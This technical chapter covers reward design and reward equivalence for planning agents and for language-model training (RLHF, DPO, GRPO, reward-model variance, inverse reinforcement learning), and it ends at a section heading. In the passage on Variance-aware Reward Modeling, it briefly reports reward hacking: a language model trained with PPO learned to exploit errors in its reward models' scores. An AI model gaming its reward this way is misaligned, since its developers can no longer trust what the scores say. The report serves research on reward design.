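*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) uses the telescoping sum to show that every leaf evaluation has an equivalent reward. It also proves that some rewards have no equivalent leaf evaluation. Suppose one path goes from A through B to D and another from A through C to D, and the designer reward is zero along both. A leaf evaluation depends only on where a path stops, so it gives both paths the same score, whereas a reward can score them differently by giving a positive value to the step from A to B and zero to the step from A to C.

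This extra freedom does not help a planner whose only limit is its depth, because such a planner already acts optimally with V* as the leaf evaluation. The freedom matters for planners that also make mistakes before they reach the leaves. Sorg and colleagues studied two such planners.

Sparse Sampling draws a fixed number of outcomes at random for each action instead of considering every possible outcome. Its estimates are therefore noisy, and the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 but a single sample of each returns 1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher of the two samples averages 0.5. The noise and the upward bias both build up as the tree gets deeper.

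UCT, the tree search described earlier, estimates an action's value as the average return of the simulations that begin with that action. Early simulations include bad follow-up moves, which lower the average for a good action. If one of the first two simulations reaches a goal worth 1 and the other falls into a pit worth 0, the estimate is 0.5, even though the agent would avoid the pit in practice.

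A designer can choose a reward that removes the sampling noise completely. Shaping with V* turns the reward for a step into R + γV*(s′) − V*(s). For the best action this averages 0, but single outcomes can be far above or below 0. The designer can then use redistribution to replace each outcome's reward with the average, which is Q*(s, a) − V*(s). The best action in every state now earns 0, so every imagined future state has a value of 0, and Sparse Sampling computes the correct values from any sample, at any depth.

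The two rewards in this derivation rank all policies identically, so a STARC distance between them is zero, but they are not performance-equivalent for a planner that samples.

### Marble Maze

Sorg and colleagues compared rewards with leaf evaluations in random five-by-five mazes with eight pits. The goal is in the corner opposite the start, and the designer reward is 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Both the goal and the pits send the agent back to the start. In the version for Sparse Sampling, each move has a 20% chance of sending the agent sideways.

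They searched for good rewards with PGRD, a method that treats the numbers in the agent reward as parameters of the policy. While the agent acts, PGRD estimates how changing each number would change the agent's choices, and adjusts the numbers to increase the designer reward. One search could set a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, while another could set only a potential for each state. A third agent used Sarsa to learn a potential that approximates V*.

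With two samples per action, the unrestricted rewards beat both kinds of potential at every depth and led to nearly optimal behaviour. Deeper planning helped agents that used the designer reward, but it hurt agents that used V* as a leaf evaluation, which did better planning one step ahead than three. When the leaf evaluation is accurate, deeper planning has little to correct, and each extra level adds sampling errors.

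For UCT, Sorg and colleagues removed the chance of slipping, so the main remaining problems were limited depth and search errors. The agent ran 100 simulations per decision. With the designer reward it did better at depth 15 than at depth 5, but with potentials it did better at depth 5. With unrestricted rewards it behaved nearly optimally at every depth tested. At depth 5, the agent did better with the potential that PGRD found than with the exact V* as the potential, so V* isn't always the best potential for an agent that searches imperfectly.

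The measured gap between rewards and potentials probably overstates the true gap. With Sparse Sampling, the potentials from PGRD did worse than those from Sarsa, so PGRD had not found the best potential. The unrestricted search also had many more parameters to adjust.

### Othello

Sorg's thesis makes a fairer comparison in the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions. A UCT agent played black against a fixed UCT opponent, with 100 simulations per move. The designer reward was 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

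Both searches adjusted 64 weights, one for each square of the board. The weighted sum L(s) adds a square's weight if a black piece is on it and subtracts it if a white piece is. One agent reward added L(s′) − L(s) to the designer reward, which is potential-based shaping without a discount. The other added only L(s′), so it scored every position along a simulated path, not just the last one.

Rewards had an advantage over potentials only at the middle depth, where both players looked 16 moves ahead and scoring the whole path beat all the leaf evaluations. At two moves, scoring the whole path had no advantage. At 32 moves, the best reward and the best leaf evaluation did not differ significantly. Sorg suggests that 100 simulations are so few for paths of 32 moves that search errors overwhelm both methods.

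The potentials the agent learned with Sarsa during these games also got worse with further training at depths 16 and 32. Sorg's explanation is that Sarsa is designed to estimate V*, regardless of how the planner will use the estimate. PGRD measures the planner's results, and its rewards kept improving.

### Learned rewards in larger searches

Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extended PGRD to rewards that a neural network computes from the screen. On 25 Atari games, UCT ran 100 simulations of 100 frames before each decision, and the network added a bonus to the game's own rewards. The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 games. In Q*Bert, the average score rose from 2,706 to 47,599.

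In Q*Bert, a character who steps off a pyramid falls for many frames before losing a life, so the loss can lie beyond the planner's horizon. The learned bonus penalised stepping off itself.

Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues therefore compared UCT with the bonus to UCT without it but with either twice the depth or twice the number of simulations, both of which took slightly longer. UCT with the bonus still did better than both in 15 of the 18 games. Guo and colleagues did not test a learned leaf evaluation, so the results do not show whether a potential would have worked as well.

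Designers also use potentials in tree search. In *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), the potential rises as a car gets closer to its desired speed and lane. A manoeuvre that lasts τ steps receives a shaping reward of γ^τΦ(s_{t+τ}) − Φ(s_t), which equals the discounted sum of the shaping rewards for its individual steps. The paper justifies this shaping by the theorem that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies, but a search that stops after a limited number of steps may still choose a different manoeuvre than it would without shaping.

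### Foraging with a short horizon

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg and colleagues measured how the benefit of a better reward depends on planning depth. They used the grid of three dead-end corridors described earlier, where each time the agent eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. In their first experiment, the agent can always see the worm, and looking eight steps ahead is always enough to find a path to it.

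With the designer reward, an agent that plans three steps ahead has no reason to prefer any move when the worm is more than three steps away, so it wanders at random. As before, the alternative reward functions reward eating and actions that the agent has not taken recently in the same place. The second incentive makes the agent search the corridors systematically until a worm is within three steps.

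Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials. At depth 0, changing the reward didn't help, because the agent doesn't plan and moves at random under any reward. At depth 8 and above, it didn't help either, because the designer reward already led to optimal behaviour. At depths 1 to 7, the best reward helped a great deal, and in some cases the agent did as well as one that used the designer reward and planned two steps further ahead.

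Using V* as the potential would have helped at least as much here, since the agent's only lasting limit was how far ahead it could plan. But the designer would have had to solve the task to find V*, whereas they could reward neglected actions without knowing where the worms were.

### Foraging without seeing the food

The second experiment uses the version described earlier, in which the agent cannot see the worm from a distance. The agent's planning depth is practically unlimited, but its model treats what the agent sees as the complete state of the world. The model therefore cannot represent that the agent has just checked a corridor and found it empty, so the agent gets stuck when it plans with the designer reward.

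| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Designer reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random moves | 0.0060 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Without the limit: keeps track of where the worm may be | 0.1153 |

Over 200,000 steps, these rates come to about 2; 1,200; 14,900; and 23,100 worms. The best reward thus recovered almost two-thirds of the unlimited agent's performance without correcting the model. Its large weight on neglected actions overcame the model's false predictions of a worm nearby.

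No potential over the agent's observations could have achieved this. The shaping rewards telescope along every path the agent imagines, realistic or not. With unlimited depth, the term γᵈΦ(x_d) vanishes, leaving only −Φ(x₀), which is the same for every path from x₀, so the planner's preferences don't change. A potential can compensate for a short horizon, but not for a wrong model when the horizon is unlimited.

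### Avoiding places the model gets wrong

In two further experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a way to detect its own modelling errors. In the first, a dark room covers two squares that look the same to the agent. With the designer reward, the agent repeatedly enters the room and comes out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the second, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, but the model assumes that the agent's movements do not depend on the worm's position. The agent keeps trying to push past the fan instead of walking around it.

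The new rewards combined a reward for eating, a penalty for steps that the model had recently predicted badly, and a small, fading bonus for unfamiliar actions. The table gives the designer reward per step.

| Agent reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (random moves) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
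| Rounded weights: 0.25, −1 and 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |

The best policy that avoids the trouble spot earns 0.0903 in the dark-room world and 0.0826 in the fan world, so the new rewards came close to the maximum for that strategy. In the dark-room world, all three appeared performance-equivalent in the experiment. The weights also transferred well between the two worlds, although the worlds are small and similar.

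### A reward that cancels a wrong model

In principle, a reward can cancel any error in a model. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proved this by solving the Bellman equation backwards. Let T̂ be the agent's model, however poor, and set

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ T̂(s′|s, a) V*(s′),

where Q* and V* are the correct values in the real environment under the designer reward. A planner with unlimited depth that uses T̂ and this reward then computes exactly Q*, and acts optimally.

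Suppose the agent's model of the three-cell row contains a wall between s1 and s2 that doesn't exist. The agent expects a move right from s1 to leave it in s1, so it considers the right exit unreachable and takes the left one. The formula changes two rewards, from 0 to 0.09 for moving right from s1 and from 0 to −0.09 for moving left from s2. The agent now expects to push against the wall forever and collect a discounted total of 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, which is also the true value of s1. It therefore moves right from s0 and s1, reaches s2 and leaves by the right exit.

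With the same false wall, deeper planning can make an agent perform worse. When V* is the potential, planners of depth 1 to 14 still move right from s0 and eventually reach the right exit, though some waver in s1. A planner of depth 15 takes the left exit. It relies on the false model for 15 steps, and by then discounting has reduced the potential's contribution to 0.9¹⁵ × 0.9, or about 0.19, which is less than 0.2.

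Sorg and colleagues tested a similar error by giving foraging agents a fixed map that omitted the walls between the corridors. PGRD adjusted a separate reward for every observation and action. Agents of all planning depths eventually reached optimal performance, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Deeper planners, which had done better with a correct model, now learned more slowly, and the agent that ignored the map learned fastest.

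A reward with a separate number for every observation and action can encode any policy that depends on the current observation. Finding the right numbers can therefore be as hard as learning the policy directly, and at planning depth 0, PGRD does learn the policy directly. The foraging rewards with two or three weights are better evidence that a simple reward can make up for a planner's limits.

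## Equivalent reward models in language-model training

A language model in training is also a bounded agent, because it learns from a limited sample of its own answers and usually stops well short of an optimum. Its agent reward often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

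1/(1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The scores are reliable only for answers like those in the comparisons, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. For one prompt, the language model π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and β sets its weight.

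### Shifts and scale in the ideal result

The model that maximises this objective has a simple formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, solve it for r, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and put this into the objective. The result is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π = π*.

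Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β). Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a function. At a fixed β, no other change leaves π* unchanged, because if r and r′ have the same π*, then r − r′ = β log Z(x) − β log Z′(x) for every answer the starting model can produce, and this difference depends only on the prompt.

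Shifting the reward by a function of the prompt is a case of potential-based shaping. If we treat the whole answer as one action, the prompt x is the starting state and the answer ends the episode. A potential Φ that is zero at the end of the episode then adds −Φ(x) to the reward, and Φ(x) can be any function of the prompt.

The penalty's weight β acts like a softmax agent's temperature, so scaling the reward leaves the ideal model unchanged only if the designer scales β by the same factor. Without the penalty, far more changes to the reward would leave a perfect optimiser's performance unchanged, because it would depend only on which answer has the highest reward.

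The Bradley–Terry formula also contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so people's choices cannot determine f(x) either. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore use any reward in the equivalence class, and it uses the one with the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Each class contains exactly one such reward, because the probabilities of π must add up to 1, which fixes the shift. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, which used language models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF.

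### Four scores under different procedures

Procedures that use the same reward scores differ in which changes to those scores affect the result. Suppose a language model writes four answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7. The scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without any training. The choice depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged, even if the transformation differs between prompts.

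Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains the language model on a group of answers to the same prompt. It turns each score rᵢ into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

and makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare it with a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but does not divide. An older method, RLOO, compares each score with the mean of the other answers' scores. This gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO, multiplied by 4/3 for a group of four.

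The table shows how each procedure affects the four scores. The column for the ideal model assumes that β is 1, that these are the only possible answers and that the starting model gives each a probability of 25%.

| Scores | Best of four | Top answer's probability in the ideal model | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.3, 0.9, 1.1, 1.7 | fourth | 45% | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 | −0.7, −0.1, 0.1, 0.7 |
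| Add 5 | fourth | 45% | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 | −0.7, −0.1, 0.1, 0.7 |
| Multiply by 10 | fourth | 99.7% | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 | −7, −1, 1, 7 |
| Square | fourth | 73% | −1.13, −0.43, −0.04, 1.59 | −1.16, −0.44, −0.04, 1.64 |

Squaring the rewards keeps the ranking but makes the third answer's advantage negative under both training methods. GRPO's advantages stay the same if every reward for a prompt is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, apart from the effect of a small constant that programs usually add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Other increasing transformations can change the advantages.

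There are two exceptions. If a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, GRPO gives the same advantages whichever two numbers the designer chooses, as long as right answers get the higher one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes reward normalisation as a way to set the reward's shift and scale, which people's comparisons do not determine. The choice of normalisation can affect exploration and stability when data are limited.

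### Dividing by the standard deviation changes which prompts count

Because GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, a designer cannot give some prompts more weight by making their rewards larger. If the designer doubles every score on medical questions, the rescaling undoes the change.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also gives prompts different weights. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model solves a prompt with probability p. In a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the gradient of p by this gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, whereas Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p.

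Both averages are highest when the model solves every prompt, so a model that can do this reaches the same result with either method. A model that can't may have to give up some success on one prompt to gain it on another, and the two methods weight that tradeoff differently. Under GRPO, a one-percentage-point gain on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a prompt it solves half the time.

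The prompts with extra weight often produce no update, because all the advantages are zero when every answer in a group is wrong. With eight answers and a success rate of 5%, this happens 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates. In their simulated training run on 6,000 prompts, GRPO still improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

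When an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, the division can also move the point where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated that, with a bonus for diverse answers, the division moves the probabilities at that point by up to 0.19. A nine-billion-parameter model, trained with groups of four and of eight answers, came within 0.01 of the calculated values.

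### Why low reward variance slows learning

A reward model's ranking of answers and the spread of its scores affect training separately. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the designer reward, which the paper calls the ground truth reward. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model currently gives to a prompt. It is low when the likely answers all get nearly the same score.

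A simplified model shows why the spread matters. Give each answer y its own adjustable number, and let the probabilities be the softmax of these numbers. Raising the number for y by a little changes the expected score at the rate

π(y|x) [r(x, y) − r̄(x)],

where r̄(x) is the mean score. The sizes of these rates, added up over all answers, equal the average distance of a score from the mean, which is never more than the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is tiny, the objective is almost flat in every direction, however well the reward model ranks the answers.

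A flat start would not matter much if the slope soon became steep. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't steepen quickly, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. For a language model that produces an answer token by token, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the designer reward and the reward model's scores. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and this sensitivity could in principle grow during training. High variance does not guarantee fast progress, since the reward model may rank answers in the wrong order.

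With a penalty, the variance of the scores also limits how far the ideal model can improve. When β is large, the formula for π* implies that the expected score rises by about the variance divided by β. The four scores above have a variance of 0.25, and the ideal model at β = 1 raises the mean score by 0.24. *Learning from Failures* (2026) found a similar pattern in small experiments, where the gain over a supervised model tracked the reward variance divided by a parameter that sets the strength of the change.

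### An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, so it can rank every answer correctly even when the variance of its scores is arbitrarily close to zero. Razin and colleagues construct such a model by giving all answers correctly ordered scores between 0 and 1/T. The training time needed to reach a given improvement then grows at least in proportion to T.

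They compare it with a reward model that gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others much lower scores, in the wrong order. This second reward model is almost completely inaccurate, but if the penalty is small enough, the language model trained with it reaches the same improvement in a time of at most the order of 1/p, where p is the good answer's initial probability. The proof uses the simplified model with a separate number for each answer.

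For best-of-n sampling, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because it selects the available answer with the highest designer reward.

Other tests find that success in best-of-n sampling doesn't always carry over to training. Reward models' accuracy on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicted their results in best-of-n sampling. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well when they picked the best of n answers. But when each was used to train a one-billion-parameter language model with PPO, two soon led to worse answers, as judged by a stronger reward model. The language model had learned to exploit errors in their scores, which is known as reward hacking.

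Razin and colleagues tested their theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the designer reward. They fitted five reward models to its preferences, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing data set, UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by multiplying the designer reward by 0.001 on half the prompts. Since scale affects variance, they normalised each reward across all prompts together. The table gives the variance and the accuracy on Pythia's own answers for some of these rewards.

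| Agent reward | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Half of each | 0.555 | 64% |
| Fitted only to UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| Designer reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Designer reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

Pythia was trained with RLOO three times on each reward. Training on the shrunk reward raised the designer reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the fitted reward models raised the designer reward more than training on the designer reward itself, as can happen in the optimal reward problem. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the designer reward levelled off sooner under the fitted models and sometimes fell.

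After one epoch, the increase in designer reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers, and 0.94 with the average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, including one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. In a similar experiment with a one-billion-parameter Pythia, the correlation with variance was 0.41, and it dropped to 0.26 when the fitted reward models had nearly equal variances.

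The shrunk reward is also a special case, because it differs from the designer reward only by a shift and a positive factor for each prompt. That factor changes the advantages in RLOO, but GRPO divides it out. If the penalty stays outside the normalised reward, the two rewards therefore give the same GRPO advantages for any group, apart from rounding and the small constant in the denominator. The two rewards would then be behaviour-equivalent for a model trained with GRPO, and the perfectly accurate but slow teacher would be as good as the designer reward.

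Multiplying the reward by the same large factor on every prompt is a less useful remedy. Razin and colleagues note that this also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments.

### The best teacher depends on the model

Reward variance depends on which answers the language model is likely to write. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent answer and −1 to everything else. The variance is 0.64 for a language model that writes the excellent answer 20% of the time, but 0.004 for one that writes it 0.1% of the time. GRPO's division does not fix the low variance in the second case, because fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would contain the excellent one, and all the scores in the other groups would be equal.

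When two reward models favour different excellent answers, each can be the better one for training a language model that already writes the answer that reward model favours. Razin and colleagues prove this for language models that start with the same expected designer reward, so the difference does not come from one language model being better overall.

They also trained several language models with four public reward models of two to eight billion parameters. The table shows the increase in designer reward after two epochs of RLOO for three language models of about one billion parameters each.

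| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best reward model for training, as measured by the designer reward, was different for each of the three language models, although the top two for Pythia-1B were too close to separate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three, and its own scores rose the most during training, but it was the least accurate and was never the best.

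The evidence is weaker for larger models. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the highest average for all three language models of about three billion parameters, though for the Instruct model the differences were within the variation between runs. When GRPO replaced RLOO, the four teachers raised the designer reward of Llama-3.2-1B by between 0.274 and 0.290, again too close to rank. The teachers were nearly performance-equivalent for that learner, even though the increases in their own scores ranged from 0.51 to 1.03.

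*RewardBench 2* identifies another way in which the reward model has to suit the language model it trains. In its RLHF tests, an important factor was whether the two came from the same model lineage.

### Changing the spread or the scale on purpose

If low reward variance slows learning, a designer might try to increase it without changing the ranking. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) do this for each group of answers in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*. Their method, GRPOVI, spreads the scores as widely as possible between fixed limits. It keeps the mean score, weighted by each answer's probability under the starting model, unchanged and never reverses the order of two answers.

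The adjusted scores take at most three different values, so some answers are tied. If the limits are 0 and 2 and the four answers in the earlier example are equally likely, the scores 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7 become 0, 0, 2 and 2. GRPO then gives advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, so training no longer favors the fourth answer over the third.

Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with two public reward models, using groups of eight answers and running each setting four times. GRPOVI reached a higher designer reward than plain GRPO after the same number of steps with both reward models.

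Larger variance cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation after the adjustment. In the example, the advantages have a variance of 1 with or without GRPOVI, but GRPOVI puts less weight on the extreme answers and more on those in the middle. The theorem about variance also requires one fixed reward function to be replaced with another. GRPOVI does not do this, because an answer's adjusted score depends on the rest of its group.

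Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that some changes of objective amount to a change of scale for each prompt. They start from sharpening, a side effect of training in which a model becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve, but the range of problems it can solve in several attempts often shrinks. One remedy is to reward the model for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right.

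With the usual penalty, they prove that the ideal model for pass@k is also the ideal model for ordinary single-answer training if the designer multiplies the reward on each prompt by

k(1 − p*)^(k−1),

where p* is the ideal model's own success rate on that prompt. The factor is small for easy prompts and large for hard ones. The table shows the effect for k = 4 and β = 1.

| Starting success rate | Ideal rate, ordinary reward | Factor for pass@4 | Ideal rate, pass@4 |
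|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.66 | 12.7% |
| 80% | 91.6% | 0.03 | 80.5% |

Adding a function of the prompt to the reward would have changed nothing, but multiplying the reward by a factor that depends on the prompt moves almost all the improvement from the easy problem to the hard one. Dividing β by the same factor has the same effect. In GRPO, a designer would have to change β to get this effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any factor applied to them.

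When scores are not just right or wrong, the corresponding objective is the expected highest score among k answers. Matrenok and colleagues prove that optimizing this objective is equivalent to ordinary training after an order-preserving transformation of the scores, which differs for each prompt. The transformation does not affect which answer best-of-n sampling picks from a fixed language model, but it changes which model is optimal in training.

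The KAPPO method estimates the factors or transformations once from the starting model's answers and then runs an ordinary training algorithm. On mathematics and programming tasks, it matched a method that optimises pass@k directly, while generating only a fraction as many answers.

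## What optimal and near-optimal behaviour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. This can help explain what a person or an animal is trying to achieve. It can also help when nobody knows how to write the reward down. For example, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that to specify good driving by hand, a designer would have to list every relevant behaviour and weight each one.

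Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal because all policies earn the same. A reward is partially identifiable from some kind of data if even unlimited data of that kind narrow it down only to a class of rewards. The size of that class depends on how the agent chooses its actions and on what the observer sees.

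### Watching an optimal agent

For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell proved that a policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the next states under the policy to be, on average, at least as valuable as those under any other action. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies it.

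Suppose an observer of the three-cell row knows every reward except x, the reward at the left exit. An optimal agent moves right in every cell, which shows only that x is below 0.81. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the remaining rewards, the one under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the most. If x could be anything from −1 to 1, this rule would give −1, although the true value is 0.2.

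Skalse and colleagues proved that an optimal policy determines the reward up to the full class of optimality-preserving changes described earlier, provided the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. This condition excludes the zero reward here, because an agent with that reward would sometimes move left. But if all six rewards in the row are unknown, the policy gives only three inequalities, which don't determine the value of any of the rewards.

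An observer who sees only the agent's path, not its whole policy, may learn even less. If the left exit gave 0.9, an optimal agent would leave at once and never enter s1 or s2. The observer would learn only that the agent values nothing to the right of s0 as much as the left exit.

### Watching a Boltzmann-rational agent

A Boltzmann-rational agent applies the softmax rule to the optimal Q-values, so it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. An observer who knows the temperature τ can work out the difference between two Q-values from how often the agent chooses each action:

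Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) = τ ln[π(a|s)/π(b|s)].

At temperature 1, such an agent moves right from s0 64.8% of the time and left 35.2% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.61. An observer who knows the other rewards can calculate that moving right is worth 0.81, so x must be 0.81 − 0.61 = 0.2. An estimate of x from 1,000 visits to s0 would typically be off by about 0.07.

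The agent's mistakes make this possible. At a temperature of 0.05, the agent would move left from s0 only about five times in a million visits. An observer with an ordinary amount of data would never see this move, so they would learn little more than they would from an optimal agent.

If all six rewards are unknown, the agent's choices reveal the three shortfalls for moving left, which are 0.61, 0.171 and 0.19, but not the values of the cells. As described earlier, some reward has these shortfalls for any choice of values v(s), with zero at the exits:

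R(s, a) = v(s) − shortfall(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a)v(s′).

Every choice of v therefore fits the agent's behaviour equally well. Changing v amounts to potential-based shaping. Skalse and colleagues proved that shaping and redistribution over successor states are the only changes to the reward that leave a Boltzmann-rational policy of known temperature the same.

The same holds for an entropy-regularised agent, which earns a bonus for random choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any v there is exactly one reward on states and actions that gives this agent the observed policy and the values v:

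R(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a)v(s′).

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) dates a similar result in econometrics to 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends that result beyond finite sets of states and actions. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the familiar example of a constant reward is misleading, because such a reward cannot explain every policy of an entropy-regularised agent.

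### Comparisons and gambles

A person's comparisons of paths can also provide information about a reward. Suppose the person always prefers the path with the higher return. In the three-cell row, they rank the left exit below the direct route to the right exit, so x is below 0.81. Longer routes that step back and forth give tighter bounds. The person ranks the left exit below reaching the right exit on the 15th move, which is worth 0.229, and above reaching it on the 17th, which is worth 0.185, so x is between these two values. No other comparison of episodes that start in s0 narrows this range.

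A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model used for language models, with a temperature of 1, they prefer the direct route to the right exit over the left exit 64.8% of the time. From enough repeated comparisons, the observer can again calculate that x is 0.2. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of path fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, because a single step can be compared with an empty fragment, which has zero reward. These inferences require the mistakes to have exactly the assumed form, because another kind of noise might not reveal how much the rewards differ.

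Noiseless comparisons may not even be enough to find an optimal policy. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives either 0 or a prize with equal probability. A judge who compares only outcomes ranks the three outcomes in the same order whether the prize is 1.5 or 3, but the agent should take the gamble only if the prize is 3.

Asking the judge about gambles solves this problem. In the three-cell row, compare the left exit with a gamble that leads directly to the right exit with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent wandering forever. A judge who ranks gambles by expected return is indifferent when 0.81p = 0.2, or p ≈ 0.247. This gives the ratio of the two returns, but not their scale. Skalse and colleagues proved that preferences over all such gambles determine the reward up to

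cR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where c is positive and Φ has the same value in every starting state, and up to arbitrary changes on transitions the agent can never reach. If the potential varied between starting states, shaping could change the ranking of episodes that start in different places.

Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources always narrows the class of possible rewards more than using either alone, when neither source is at least as informative as the other. For example, Q-values rule out shaping but not redistribution, while the exact returns of whole episodes rule out redistribution but not every kind of shaping.

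### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

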